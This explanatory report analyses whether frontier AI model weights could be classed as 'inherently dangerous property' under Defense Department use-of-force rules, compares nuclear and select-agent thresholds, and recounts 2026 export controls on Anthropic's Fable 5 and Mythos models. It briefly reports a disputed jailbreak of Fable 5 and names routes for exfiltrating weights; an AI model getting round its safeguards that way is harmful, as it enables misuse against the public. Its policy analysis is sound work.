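# Capability thresholds and whether AI model weights could be "inherently dangerous property"

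## What is "inherently dangerous property", and what does the label allow?

"Inherently dangerous property" is a class of items in the US Department of Defense's rules on the use of force that includes explosives, chemical agents, dangerous pathogens and plutonium. Under certain conditions, the rules allow a guard to shoot a person to stop the theft of such an item. The rules leave open whether the weights of an advanced AI model could belong to this class. The question would arise if, for example, a guard had to decide whether to shoot an unarmed thief who had threatened nobody but was leaving a military computing site with a copy of a model's weights on a drive.

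Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. RAND, a US research institute, warns that an attacker who obtains the weights gains a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the developer's work. Safeguards such as content filters offer little protection after a theft. According to *Public Safety*, a publication of the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), a person with direct access to the weights can remove these safeguards with less money and skill than it takes to train a new model.

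Developers and some lawmakers have set capability thresholds for frontier models, which are the most capable models of their time. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protection. Thresholds for biological weapons often depend on uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to complete a harmful task with the model than with other help they could get.

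### Three classes of property

The rules are in Directive 5210.56, the Department of Defense's *Arming and the Use of Force* (2016), last amended in November 2020. It is still in force. The official list, *DoW Directives*, from what is now called the Department of War, has entries from as late as June 2026 and shows no newer change to 5210.56. SOFX's *Pentagon Orders Bases to Allow Off-Duty Troops to Carry Personal Firearms* (2026) reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth told bases in April 2026 to let off-duty troops carry their own guns for personal protection, not to guard property.

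Ordinarily, a guard may use deadly force only against a person who, on a reasonable view, poses an imminent threat of killing or seriously injuring someone. The directive adds other circumstances, three of which concern property. In those three, the danger may come from the property itself, regardless of what the person taking it is doing at the time. If a thief is unarmed and threatens nobody, whether the guard may shoot depends on how the department classifies the stolen item.

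| Class | What the property must be | Who decides | Acts that may justify deadly force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets vital to national security | Property, whether or not the department owns it, whose theft or sabotage would seriously jeopardize a national defense mission and would also create an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm | The President | Actual theft or sabotage |
| Inherently dangerous property | Property that would create an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm in the hands of an unauthorized individual | The on-scene commander | Actual theft or sabotage |
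| National critical infrastructure | Public utilities or similar infrastructure, vital to public health or safety, damage to which would create an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm | The President | Sabotage or destruction |

The label "national critical infrastructure" is of little use against theft. If a President applied it to a data center, the label would give guards a ground to shoot a saboteur, but not someone who copied files without damaging anything.

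The category of "assets vital to national security" comes closer to covering model weights, because the directive's examples include restricted areas containing "sensitive codes", which are a kind of information. But its test is stricter, because the loss must endanger a defense mission as well as lives. An item that meets this test because of what a thief could do with it will usually be inherently dangerous too. Special nuclear material (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) is listed as an example of both. The directive specifies no quantity of that material, although other nuclear rules do.

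On-scene commanders decide what counts as inherently dangerous property, without the President's involvement. The examples range from arms, ammunition and explosives to rockets and portable missiles. They also include special nuclear materials, chemical agents, and biological select agents and toxins, but the list is not exhaustive. The Marine Corps (2013) also requires its own units to classify such property in writing. Procedurally, a commander whose site holds frontier model weights could therefore classify them as inherently dangerous without any new law, but whether that classification would be correct depends on the definition.

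### The definition in five elements

An item is inherently dangerous property only if it satisfies all of the following:

1. It is property.
2. The person who would hold it is unauthorized.
3. That person's possession of it would create a threat.
4. The threat is imminent.
5. The threat is one of death or serious bodily harm.

The glossary has no entry for "property" alone, and it defines "DoD property" as real property, meaning land and buildings, which plainly does not fit rockets or ammunition. All the examples are physical things that the owner no longer has once they are stolen, whereas weights are data that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. A drive is property on any view, so weights carried out on one probably meet this element, even though the danger lies in the data and not in the drive. Theft over a network is harder to fit in. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*,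 from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists main networks, management networks and covert channels as routes by which attackers could move the very large weight files out of a data center. A guard may have nobody within reach when weights are stolen this way.

The definition sets no condition on the unauthorized individual's skill, equipment or motive. That hardly matters for a hand grenade, because almost anyone can use one. But a frontier model needs a good deal of computing hardware, so the same file might be dangerous in the hands of a well-funded group but not a burglar who wants a ransom. The realistic thief is closer to the dangerous end of that range. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) names capable nation-state actors and sophisticated insiders as the people frontier data centers must defend against.

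"Would create" is the causal element, meaning that the threat must result from the thief's having this item. "Would" is stronger than "could", though the directive doesn't specify a probability. If the thief could do the same harm with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the theft creates little new threat. The harm that stolen weights add beyond the best free alternative is usually called marginal risk.

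The department defines "imminent" as "a level of certainty that something is ready to happen", and ties it to circumstances more than to a fixed period of time. In the glossary of the Department of Defense's *Carrying of Firearms and the Use of Force by DoD Personnel* (2011), which the present directive replaced, "imminent" did not necessarily mean "immediate" or "instantaneous". The military's 2005 standing rules for the use of force, which the Department of Defense (2023) released in answer to a records request, contain the same qualification and add that a person with both the capability and the demonstrated intent to kill may count as an imminent threat. A delay of some weeks between theft and harm therefore does not by itself rule out weights. Nor do intermediate steps, since a thief who steals enriched uranium still has to build something with it. But the harm must still be "ready to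 happen", and it is far from ready if the thief must first set up the model, learn from it, obtain materials and make a weapon.

The final element covers only physical harm to people. The 2011 glossary described serious bodily harm as involving a substantial risk of death, extreme pain, lasting disfigurement or the lasting loss of a bodily function. The present glossary does not define the phrase, but nothing suggests a wider meaning. IAPS puts the investment behind a set of frontier weights at hundreds of millions of dollars, but neither that investment nor the loss of a lead over a foreign rival is relevant to this element.

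### How the test became stricter

Model weights would have qualified more easily under the older rules. The Department of the Army's *Use of Force by Personnel Engaged in Law Enforcement and Security Duties*, a 1983 rule still in the 2017 edition of the federal code, let guards use deadly force to stop the theft of property that "could cause deadly harm" in the wrong hands. The Department of Defense's *Use of Deadly Force and the Carrying of Firearms by DoD Personnel* (1992) required "a substantial potential danger" of death or serious bodily harm. The 2005 standing rules already had the current wording, under which the property "would create an imminent threat". A model that gave real help toward a biological weapon would fairly easily meet the 1983 wording and arguably meet the 1992 wording, but the current wording is much harder to meet.

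The national security classes also narrowed. In 1983 the Army recognized property or information that was "vital" to national security, and a lower class that was only "substantially important". A commander could place an item in the lower class based on the mission and its requirements, and guards could then use deadly force against actual theft, damage or espionage, even if the item endangered nobody's life. AI weights would have fit naturally in this lower class, because they are important information and a commander's designation would have been enough.

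That class has no counterpart in the 1992 directive, which kept only assets "vital to national security". In 1992, vital assets needed neither a presidential decision nor a threat to life, but both conditions were in place by 2005. The Army followed later. The Department of the Army's *Carrying of Firearms and Use of Force for Law Enforcement, Security, Counterintelligence* (2015) proposed to drop "substantially important" property, but repeated the 1992 formula on dangerous items, which the Department of Defense had by then abandoned. The Department of the Army's *Use of Force by Personnel Engaged in Law Enforcement and Security Duties* (2018) removed the entire part from the federal code because it was internal policy, and referred readers to Army Regulation 190-14.

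The 1983 rule is modest evidence against treating weights as inherently dangerous property. It mentioned information only in the national security classes, and its clause on dangerous items covered only property, so its drafters apparently did not think of data as something that could kill. But the Army wrote that rule, while the department wrote the directive, and nobody in 1983 had a file that could coach a novice through laboratory work. In favor of including weights, the department has extended its list of dangerous items before. Biological select agents and toxins appear among its examples in 2011 but not in 1992 or 2005.

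### What a guard may do

Even if a commander classified model weights as inherently dangerous property, the directive would cover only guards who are members of the armed forces, civilian employees of the department, or contractors whose defense contracts require firearms. It does not cover guards whom an AI company hires for its own data center. Private companies build and hold most frontier models, so the label would not change the powers of most people who now protect weights.

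A covered guard must use less than deadly force if it could reasonably be expected to achieve the same result without unreasonably increasing the danger to the guard or to others. Guards may also use such force to protect ordinary property. For example, a guard may detain a thief carrying a laptop, and overcome resistance, without any finding that the laptop is dangerous. Classifying property as inherently dangerous changes only what a guard may do when lesser force would fail. Even then, the guard must give an oral warning before shooting if the situation permits, and warning shots are forbidden in the United States outside a narrow exception for naval vessels and piers. A guard may not fire solely to disable a moving vehicle that threatens nobody, and the directive does not specify whether a car with inherently dangerous property in the trunk counts as a threat.

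Any use of force must also be reasonable in all the circumstances. The directive takes its standard from *Graham v. Connor* (1989), in which the US Supreme Court asked whether an officer's force was objectively reasonable. In the 2011 version, the Department of Defense said this meant judging force as a reasonable employee on the scene would, perhaps with only a split second to decide, rather than with hindsight. A commander's classification would be one of the facts such an employee knows, but it would not make every shot at a thief reasonable.

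The 2005 rules also let a combatant commander authorize troops to pursue stolen property that is inherently dangerous, if police or other security forces are not reasonably available and the pursuit is immediate, continuous and uninterrupted. That makes sense for a crate of missiles. But a thief who steals model weights may have sent the file to someone else before the pursuers catch up, and that person would still have a copy after the troops recovered the drive.

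### Whether anyone has classified model weights

No public document shows that a President has designated model weights as an asset vital to national security, or that a commander has classed them as inherently dangerous property. Either decision could still have been made, because the directive does not require anyone to publish it, and a commander's written classification could be kept in the base's own files. Based on the public record, the guard in the opening case is allowed to seize the thief but not to shoot.

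The nearest official label is "covered frontier model", from the White House's June 2, 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), agencies are to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and set the threshold for the label, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models meet it. The order also provides for giving federal agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure access to covered models where appropriate, an arrangement that does not exist for nerve gas. The label marks a model as powerful and useful, but it is not a finding that possession of the weights would put lives in imminent danger.

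Three days later President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that deals with theft directly. It instructs the defense secretary, the director of the National Security Agency and other officials to work with companies to keep advanced models from being stolen or copied, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), which doesn't mention designating weights as any class of property. The help extends to the physical security of data centers, but only for "willing" companies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes commissioning high-security AI computing facilities for national security work. If the department's own personnel or armed contractors guard those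 facilities, Directive 5210.56 will apply there, and a commander at the facility will have the authority to decide whether the weights are inherently dangerous property.

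## How does the law decide which materials are dangerous enough?

The directive's examples of inherently dangerous property include special nuclear material and biological select agents and toxins. Civilian law already defines those terms, so a commander who guards plutonium or plague bacteria does not have to work out whether they are dangerous. No law has done the same for model weights. Weights can therefore be compared with these materials on how the materials got their status and how much of each triggers the strictest protection.

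### Adding a nuclear material

Congress itself named plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium as special nuclear material in the Atomic Energy Act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, can add others by a procedure in the U.S. Code's *Special Nuclear Material*:

1. The NRC finds that the material can release substantial quantities of atomic energy.
2. The NRC finds that adding it serves the common defense and security.
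3. The President expressly assents in writing.
4. The NRC sends its determination and the President's assent to the energy committees of Congress, and the addition takes effect only after 30 days with Congress in session.

The 30 days exclude adjournments of more than three days, and the committees can waive some or all of the wait by written resolution. They have no vote on the addition itself, although the delay would give Congress time to pass a law against it.

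The first finding is a matter of physics, even though the statute doesn't quantify "substantial". The second is a policy judgment, so a material could meet the first and still stay off the list. Neither finding requires an imminent threat or depends on who might steal the material. But the procedure is much more demanding than a commander's classification of property as inherently dangerous, which requires no technical finding.

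The same steps apply to "source material", the raw material for the nuclear industry, except that the NRC must find that the substance is "essential to the production of special nuclear material" (U.S. Code, 2010). The law thus puts an ingredient in a different class from the product. This distinction matters for AI because much of the concern about frontier models is that they would help somebody make a weapon, not that the model file is itself a weapon.

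A listed nuclear material can still be held legally under a license. The federal government owned all special nuclear material until Congress ended that rule in 1964, and the NRC now licenses others to hold it for purposes such as research and medical therapy. The licensing criteria depend on the material's physical characteristics, quantity and intended use.

### The formula quantity

A few grams of plutonium are special nuclear material, but they don't require an armed response team. The strictest protection begins at the "formula quantity", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* sets as follows:

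grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium) ≥ 5,000

Uranium-235 counts only if it is in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, and the rest of the metal does not count. The NRC also calls a formula quantity a Category I quantity (*Formula quantity*).

Suppose a licensed plant holds 1,500 grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 1,200 grams of plutonium. The plutonium counts as 3,000, so the total is 4,500, which is below the threshold of 5,000. Another 200 grams of plutonium, about two teaspoons of metal, would add 500 and bring the plant to the threshold. Two kilograms of plutonium would reach it alone, as would five kilograms of uranium-235. No amount of uranium enriched to less than 20 percent would reach it.

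At 4,500 grams, the plant is in Category II, which the NRC calls "moderate strategic significance", and must follow *Licensee fixed site and in-transit requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations. At 5,000 grams, it must instead follow *Physical Protection Requirements at Fixed Sites* and *General performance objective and requirements*, in the same code.

| | At 4,500 (Category II) | At 5,000 (Category I) |
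|---|---|---|
| Aim | Minimize the chance of theft and help recover missing material | Give "high assurance" against unreasonable risk, including from a defined theft or sabotage threat |
| Barriers | A lit, monitored area with controlled access | At least three physical barriers, and usually a vault for material that could go straight into a bomb |
| Access | People whose duties require it, and escorted visitors | The same need for access, and at least two people in the material area |
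| Searches on exit | Random searches of vehicles and packages | Searches of all vehicles and packages, and two separate searches of each person |
| Guards | At least one watchman per shift, who need not carry a gun | An armed team of at least five, plus other guards or armed staff |

Category I sites must also run exercises for each shift at least every four months. A third of these are force-on-force exercises, in which the guards face a mock attack, and the NRC watches one of them each year. Category III, below Category II, starts at just over 15 grams of plutonium and has even lighter requirements. Sites need a controlled area, monitoring, and a watchman or an offsite force to respond.

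The plutonium itself does not change between 4,500 and 5,000. The NRC accepts a somewhat arbitrary line because a plant can check it with a scale and an assay, and it has rules for cases where the amount alone would be a poor guide to the danger. It counts separate sites as one if it considers them close enough together. If two Category II shipments on the road at the same time would together make a formula quantity, the NRC can delay one of them. The rules are looser for material that is hard to separate from other radioactive substances and gives off more than one gray of radiation per hour at one meter, enough to make a person beside it ill. A formula quantity of that material needs two barriers instead of three, presumably because a thief would struggle to carry it off or use it.

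The NRC's rule for Category I sites requires guards to intercept anyone leaving with special nuclear material, but allows deadly force only when a guard reasonably believes it is necessary in self-defense or to defend others. The formula therefore governs walls, searches and staffing, but a quantity above the threshold does not by itself give a private guard the right to shoot a fleeing thief.

### Pathogens and toxins

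The test for pathogens and toxins leaves more to judgment. Under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, the Secretary of Health and Human Services must list every agent or toxin that "has the potential to pose a severe threat" to people's health and safety. Before listing one, the Secretary must consider:

- the effect of exposure on human health
- how contagious the agent is, and how it reaches people
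- whether effective treatments and vaccines are available
- any other criteria the Secretary considers appropriate, including the needs of children and other vulnerable people

The Secretary must also consult other federal agencies and scientific experts. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the part of the health department that runs the list, breaks the criteria into more specific factors but has no formula for combining them. The factors in the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) include the share of patients who die, how stable the agent is in air, how easy it is to produce and how easily someone could alter its genes.

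"Has the potential to pose" is a much weaker phrase than the directive's "would create an imminent threat". Yet the directive lists select agents among its examples, even though a thief with a vial would usually still have to grow the agent and spread it. As with enriched uranium, the remaining steps do not disqualify the item, but this thief already has what causes the disease.

The rules set quantities for toxins, which are poisons that cannot reproduce. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins*, one lead researcher may control up to 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin, 1,000 milligrams of ricin or 10,000 milligrams of T-2 toxin without coming under the full requirements. In its 2024 rule, the health department raised the limit for conotoxins, a group of paralytic poisons, from 100 to 200 milligrams. Officials compared the conotoxins' lethal dose with those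 of other toxins, and used Department of Homeland Security models of attacks through air and food to judge how much an attacker would need. This is the closest the biological rules come to the nuclear formula. Live pathogens have no such allowance, because a small sample can grow into a large one.

Executive Order 13546 created a stricter class within the list, called Tier 1. It covers agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most significant potential for mass casualties or devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. In August 2026, 13 of the 44 entries that cover threats to people were in Tier 1, including smallpox, Ebola, anthrax and plague. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents need tighter security and an occupational health program for staff.

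Two decisions in the 2024 rule show how officials apply the Tier 1 test. They moved Nipah virus up to Tier 1 because it spreads between people, kills an estimated 40 to 100 percent of patients and can infect at a low dose. Nine of the ten commenters on that change had opposed it. The health department also kept the bacteria that make botulinum toxin in Tier 1, despite concluding that they "do not meet the standard of Tier 1". The toxin itself would stay in Tier 1, and several commenters had warned that separate rules for the toxin and its source would confuse laboratories. An item can therefore stay in Tier 1 for administrative reasons even if it does not meet the standard itself. Such looseness would be more dangerous in a rule on deadly force, where it could lead to someone's death, than in this one, where a higher tier takes up a laboratory's money and time.

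### How an agent comes off the list

The Secretary must review the list at least every two years. Additions are fairly common. For example, CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) added the Chapare and Lujo viruses. Additions can also take effect quickly, as when the health department listed hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses in November 2021, sixteen months before it published a final rule on them.

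Removal is slower. In March 2020 CDC asked the public whether three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock, should stay on the list. Of 335 comments, 325 supported removing at least one of them and two favored keeping them. A committee of federal experts met seven times that year to consider the replies. The formal proposal came in January 2024 and the final rule in December, and the three species came off the list on January 16, 2025, almost five years after the first notice. The department cited low mortality, rare transmission between people and the availability of treatment, none of which was a recent discovery.

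The two-year rule did not prevent this delay. The Department of Agriculture explained in its companion rule in the Federal Register (2024) that it had begun the review within two years of completing the previous one. On that reading, the law limits the time between reviews but not the length of each review. The same pace would be too slow for AI, because a model at the frontier when a review began would be long out of date when it ended.

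In the *Brucella* case, commenters also told CDC that the rules had held back work on vaccines and diagnostic tests and had led fewer people to enter the field. For agents that threaten animals or plants, the U.S. Code's *Regulation of certain biological agents and toxins* requires the Secretary of Agriculture to consider whether listing would substantially harm research into solutions for the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off the list. APHIS, the department's animal and plant health service, reports that the working group for the latest review took this into account. The human health statute does not list harm to research among its criteria, although it separately requires "appropriate availability" of agents for research and education.

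Weakened strains can qualify for a narrower exclusion. A laboratory can send the health department a written request with scientific evidence that its strain poses no severe threat, and can ask for reconsideration if the department refuses. The department publishes the strains it excludes. If anyone later restores a strain's virulence, the full rules apply again. An AI model excluded because of its safeguards would need a similar condition, since a thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

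One commenter on the 2024 rule argued that lists cannot keep up with engineered or unknown agents and that CDC should regulate by level of risk instead. CDC replied that the statute requires a list, but that it might consider more tiers at the next review. The objection is somewhat persuasive for pathogens and more so for software, because developers release new versions all the time.

### Military arms and explosives

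The Department of Defense grades its own weapons for storage and transport. Its *Safeguarding Sensitive Conventional Arms, Ammunition, and Explosives* (2014) places sensitive items in four Security Risk Categories, numbered I to IV. A companion manual assigns each item to a category and sets minimum security standards. The under secretary for intelligence and security is responsible for the policy, which does not cover nuclear, chemical or biological material. Each storage site must have its own analysis of threats and vulnerabilities before it opens, updated at least once a year.

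These rules define weapons by their purpose. An explosive, for example, is a compound, mixture or device whose "primary or common purpose" is to function by explosion. A general-purpose AI model would fail such a test because few people use one to cause harm. The nuclear test depends on what a material can do, regardless of its owner's purpose, and a frontier model could qualify only on that basis.

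### What the schemes have in common

Before any theft happens, officials under all of these schemes make the difficult judgment about which kinds of items are dangerous. The people who guard or inspect an item then only have to recognize it, by testing the isotope and weighing the material, identifying the species, or checking the type of weapon. Protection rises in steps, so most regulated items never need the strictest measures. The civilian lists are public, so a laboratory or plant can find out in advance what it must do.

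The procedures for removing a material from a list differ much more than the procedures for adding one. Only the select agent law requires regular review. The nuclear procedure covers only additions, and Congress would have to amend the Atomic Energy Act to remove plutonium. In practice, a plant can leave Category I by holding less material or by diluting its uranium to below 20 percent enrichment.

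Pathogens also differ from nuclear material in that their theft can be harder to detect. A plant can weigh its plutonium and find that some is missing, but a thief can take a trace of a bacterial culture and grow more, and the laboratory may never notice. Model weights raise a similar problem, because a thief can copy them and leave the original behind. Since the law regulates pathogens anyway, this is not in itself a reason to keep weights off a list of dangerous items. Their peaceful uses are not in themselves a reason either, since pathogens and nuclear material both have peaceful uses.

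Precedents for treating information as a dangerous material are harder to find. The select agent rules cover physical nucleic acids that can produce an infectious virus, but do not list their genetic sequences as data. Nuclear law does restrict some unclassified information, called Safeguards Information, which includes detailed security plans for nuclear sites. Part of the test is whether disclosure could reasonably be expected to harm the public by "significantly increasing the likelihood" of theft or sabotage, which is close to what AI developers mean by uplift. People must need the information for their work and pass a background check to get access, but the NRC does not class the plans as nuclear material.

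## How has US law treated dangerous AI models so far?

Export control law applies to information as well as physical goods, so it can cover model weights more easily than the nuclear and biological lists can. US companies need a license to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who gets one. The department has applied this law to frontier models twice. In January 2025 it issued a general rule on model weights, which it abandoned four months later. In June 2026 it sent a letter to one company, Anthropic, which then switched off its two most powerful models for all customers worldwide.

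### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days in office. The rule capped chip exports to particular countries and added entry 4E091 to the export control list, covering the weights of closed models, whose developers don't release them. The entry had a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations during training. It excluded open-weight models because nobody can practically contain a file after it is published, as Reddie explained in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

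Like the formula quantity for plutonium, a count of training operations is attractive because a developer can calculate it in advance and an inspector can check it. But the formula quantity measures materials that Congress had already identified as dangerous. Nobody had made a comparable finding about model weights, and the size of a training run is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A model could exceed the threshold and be no use to a weapon-maker, while a smaller model with specialized training in dangerous biology could stay below it.

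In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Lawyers describe the rule's status differently. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as rescinded, while according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the administration has a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, entry 4E091 has no practical effect today. Even in force, it would have applied only to owners and others who wanted to send weights abroad, and would have given guards no new power to stop a thief.

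### The letter of June 12, 2026

Anthropic had warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and kept it from wide release. On June 9, 2026, the company released Fable 5, a weaker version for the public, with safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a license to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any country. It also needed a license to transfer either model to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

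Lutnick used an is-informed letter, in which BIS confidentially tells a single company that it needs a license for a named export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. By contrast, to add a nuclear material to its list, the NRC needs the President's written assent and must wait 30 days while the proposal is before Congress. Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and within hours disabled both models for everyone, because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones.

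Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

- **The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, section 4817(b)(1).** The Commerce Department may set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- **The Export Administration Regulations, section 744.22(b).** BIS may require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

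Neither ground requires a threat to anyone's life. The 2018 act's criterion is how much a technology matters to the country, which resembles the directive's class of assets vital to national security. Section 744.22(b), like the definition of inherently dangerous property, covers the danger of something reaching the wrong hands. But "unacceptable risk" is a much lower standard than "would create an imminent threat", and a foreign intelligence service could use a model to read American officials' email for years without killing anyone.

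### The disputed jailbreak

The letter followed a warning from another US company. Reddie says that a researcher at Amazon had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in Fable 5, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as essentially a request to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. According to Anthropic,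 the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

Officials may also have worried about China. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to the model, but the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

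In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body for AI models, as the office that makes such assessments. He also said BIS had not put the letter through interagency review, because is-informed letters do not need it.

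Anthropic's defense is that blocking Fable denies an attacker very little if other models can find the same flaws. Hoefer calls this the incremental-risk approach and contrasts it with a capability-based approach, under which a sensitive ability is enough to justify control even if rival models have it too. The capability-based approach is easier to administer because officials need not know what every other model can do. Another serious argument for it is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

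That argument is somewhat persuasive for export licenses, where a mistake means lost sales and goodwill. It is less persuasive for inherently dangerous property, because the directive's definition requires that possessing the item "would create" the threat.

### How the government lifted the controls

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, soon signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. In a June 18 letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick what evidence the department had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether open-weight models still in public use had the same ability. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018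 act requires before identifying an emerging technology.

On June 26 Lutnick partly reversed the order. A second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to more than 100 US companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees. It also let Anthropic's own foreign employees use the model again. According to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but he reserved the right to adjust the requirements. The letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5.

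The rest of the controls ended on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic announced that day that the Commerce Department had lifted them for both models and that Fable 5 would return worldwide on July 1. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter that Reuters had seen, reported that Lutnick acted after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively.

Anthropic's commitments appear to have changed more in those 18 days than its models' underlying abilities did, and those commitments helped to end the control altogether. By contrast, plutonium stays on the list of special nuclear material even when a nuclear plant gets permission to hold it by promising to guard it well. The difference suggests that Lutnick was judging how Anthropic managed access to its models, and had not decided that the weights were dangerous in themselves.

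A customer's lawsuit challenged the letter but did not settle whether it was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to vacate the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, called the model integral to its platform, and argued that the order went beyond the 2018 act. Legion also argued that Fable and its outputs are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the President's emergency sanctions powers. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

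### Weights, outputs or access

The Commerce Department has used is-informed letters fairly regularly to block sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, as Just Security notes. Lawyers called this letter unprecedented mainly because of its breadth. Lutnick relied on a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries, but he required a license for foreign nationals everywhere, so a Canadian paralegal needed the same permission as a Russian intelligence officer.

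The letter also left unclear what the company would be exporting. Lutnick required a license for "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", without mentioning weights. Mayer Brown's lawyers write that, if the models themselves are the controlled item, the department would be controlling a model rather than its weights or source code for the first time. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that export law might cover.

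| What the law might control | What would count as an export | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Sending the file abroad, or letting a foreign employee work with it | Ordinary users never receive the file, so the control would mostly affect the developer's own staff |
| Outputs | Giving a foreign user information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as cyberattack software | The letter named no outputs and no such items |
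| Access | Letting a foreign national use the model over the internet | BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside its controls |

In practice the letter controlled access, which is the hardest of these to defend. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that the bill implies BIS does not yet have that power.

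The government could reply that access lets a rival copy the model by distillation, which means training another model on the original's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to a practice with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code, slowly and imperfectly, from the version that runs on a computer, but the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Distillation is similar, so it is hard to see why the possibility of it should turn access into an export.

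Rozenshtein calls model weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, and the Harvard essay accepts that giving someone access to the weights probably releases technology. Export law can therefore treat the file as an item with its own legal status, even though the owner still has the original after a transfer. This means officials can regulate weights without first deciding whether they are a physical object. But it doesn't settle whether weights count as "property" under the directive, because export law covers plenty of information that nobody owns.

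### Information that is secret from its creation

The Atomic Energy Act goes further than export law for one kind of information. A document normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Under the act, however, certain information about nuclear weapons is "restricted data" from the moment somebody creates it, even a private citizen who has never seen a classified file. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. Anyone who communicates restricted data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that somebody will use it to do so, can go to prison. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to violate the act.

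Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, argue that the doctrine could apply to AI models, relying mainly on a 1979 case. The writer Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and officials and gathered public information for an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued *The Progressive*, the magazine that planned to print it. The government conceded that much of the science was already public, but argued that the article would reveal "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction against publication.

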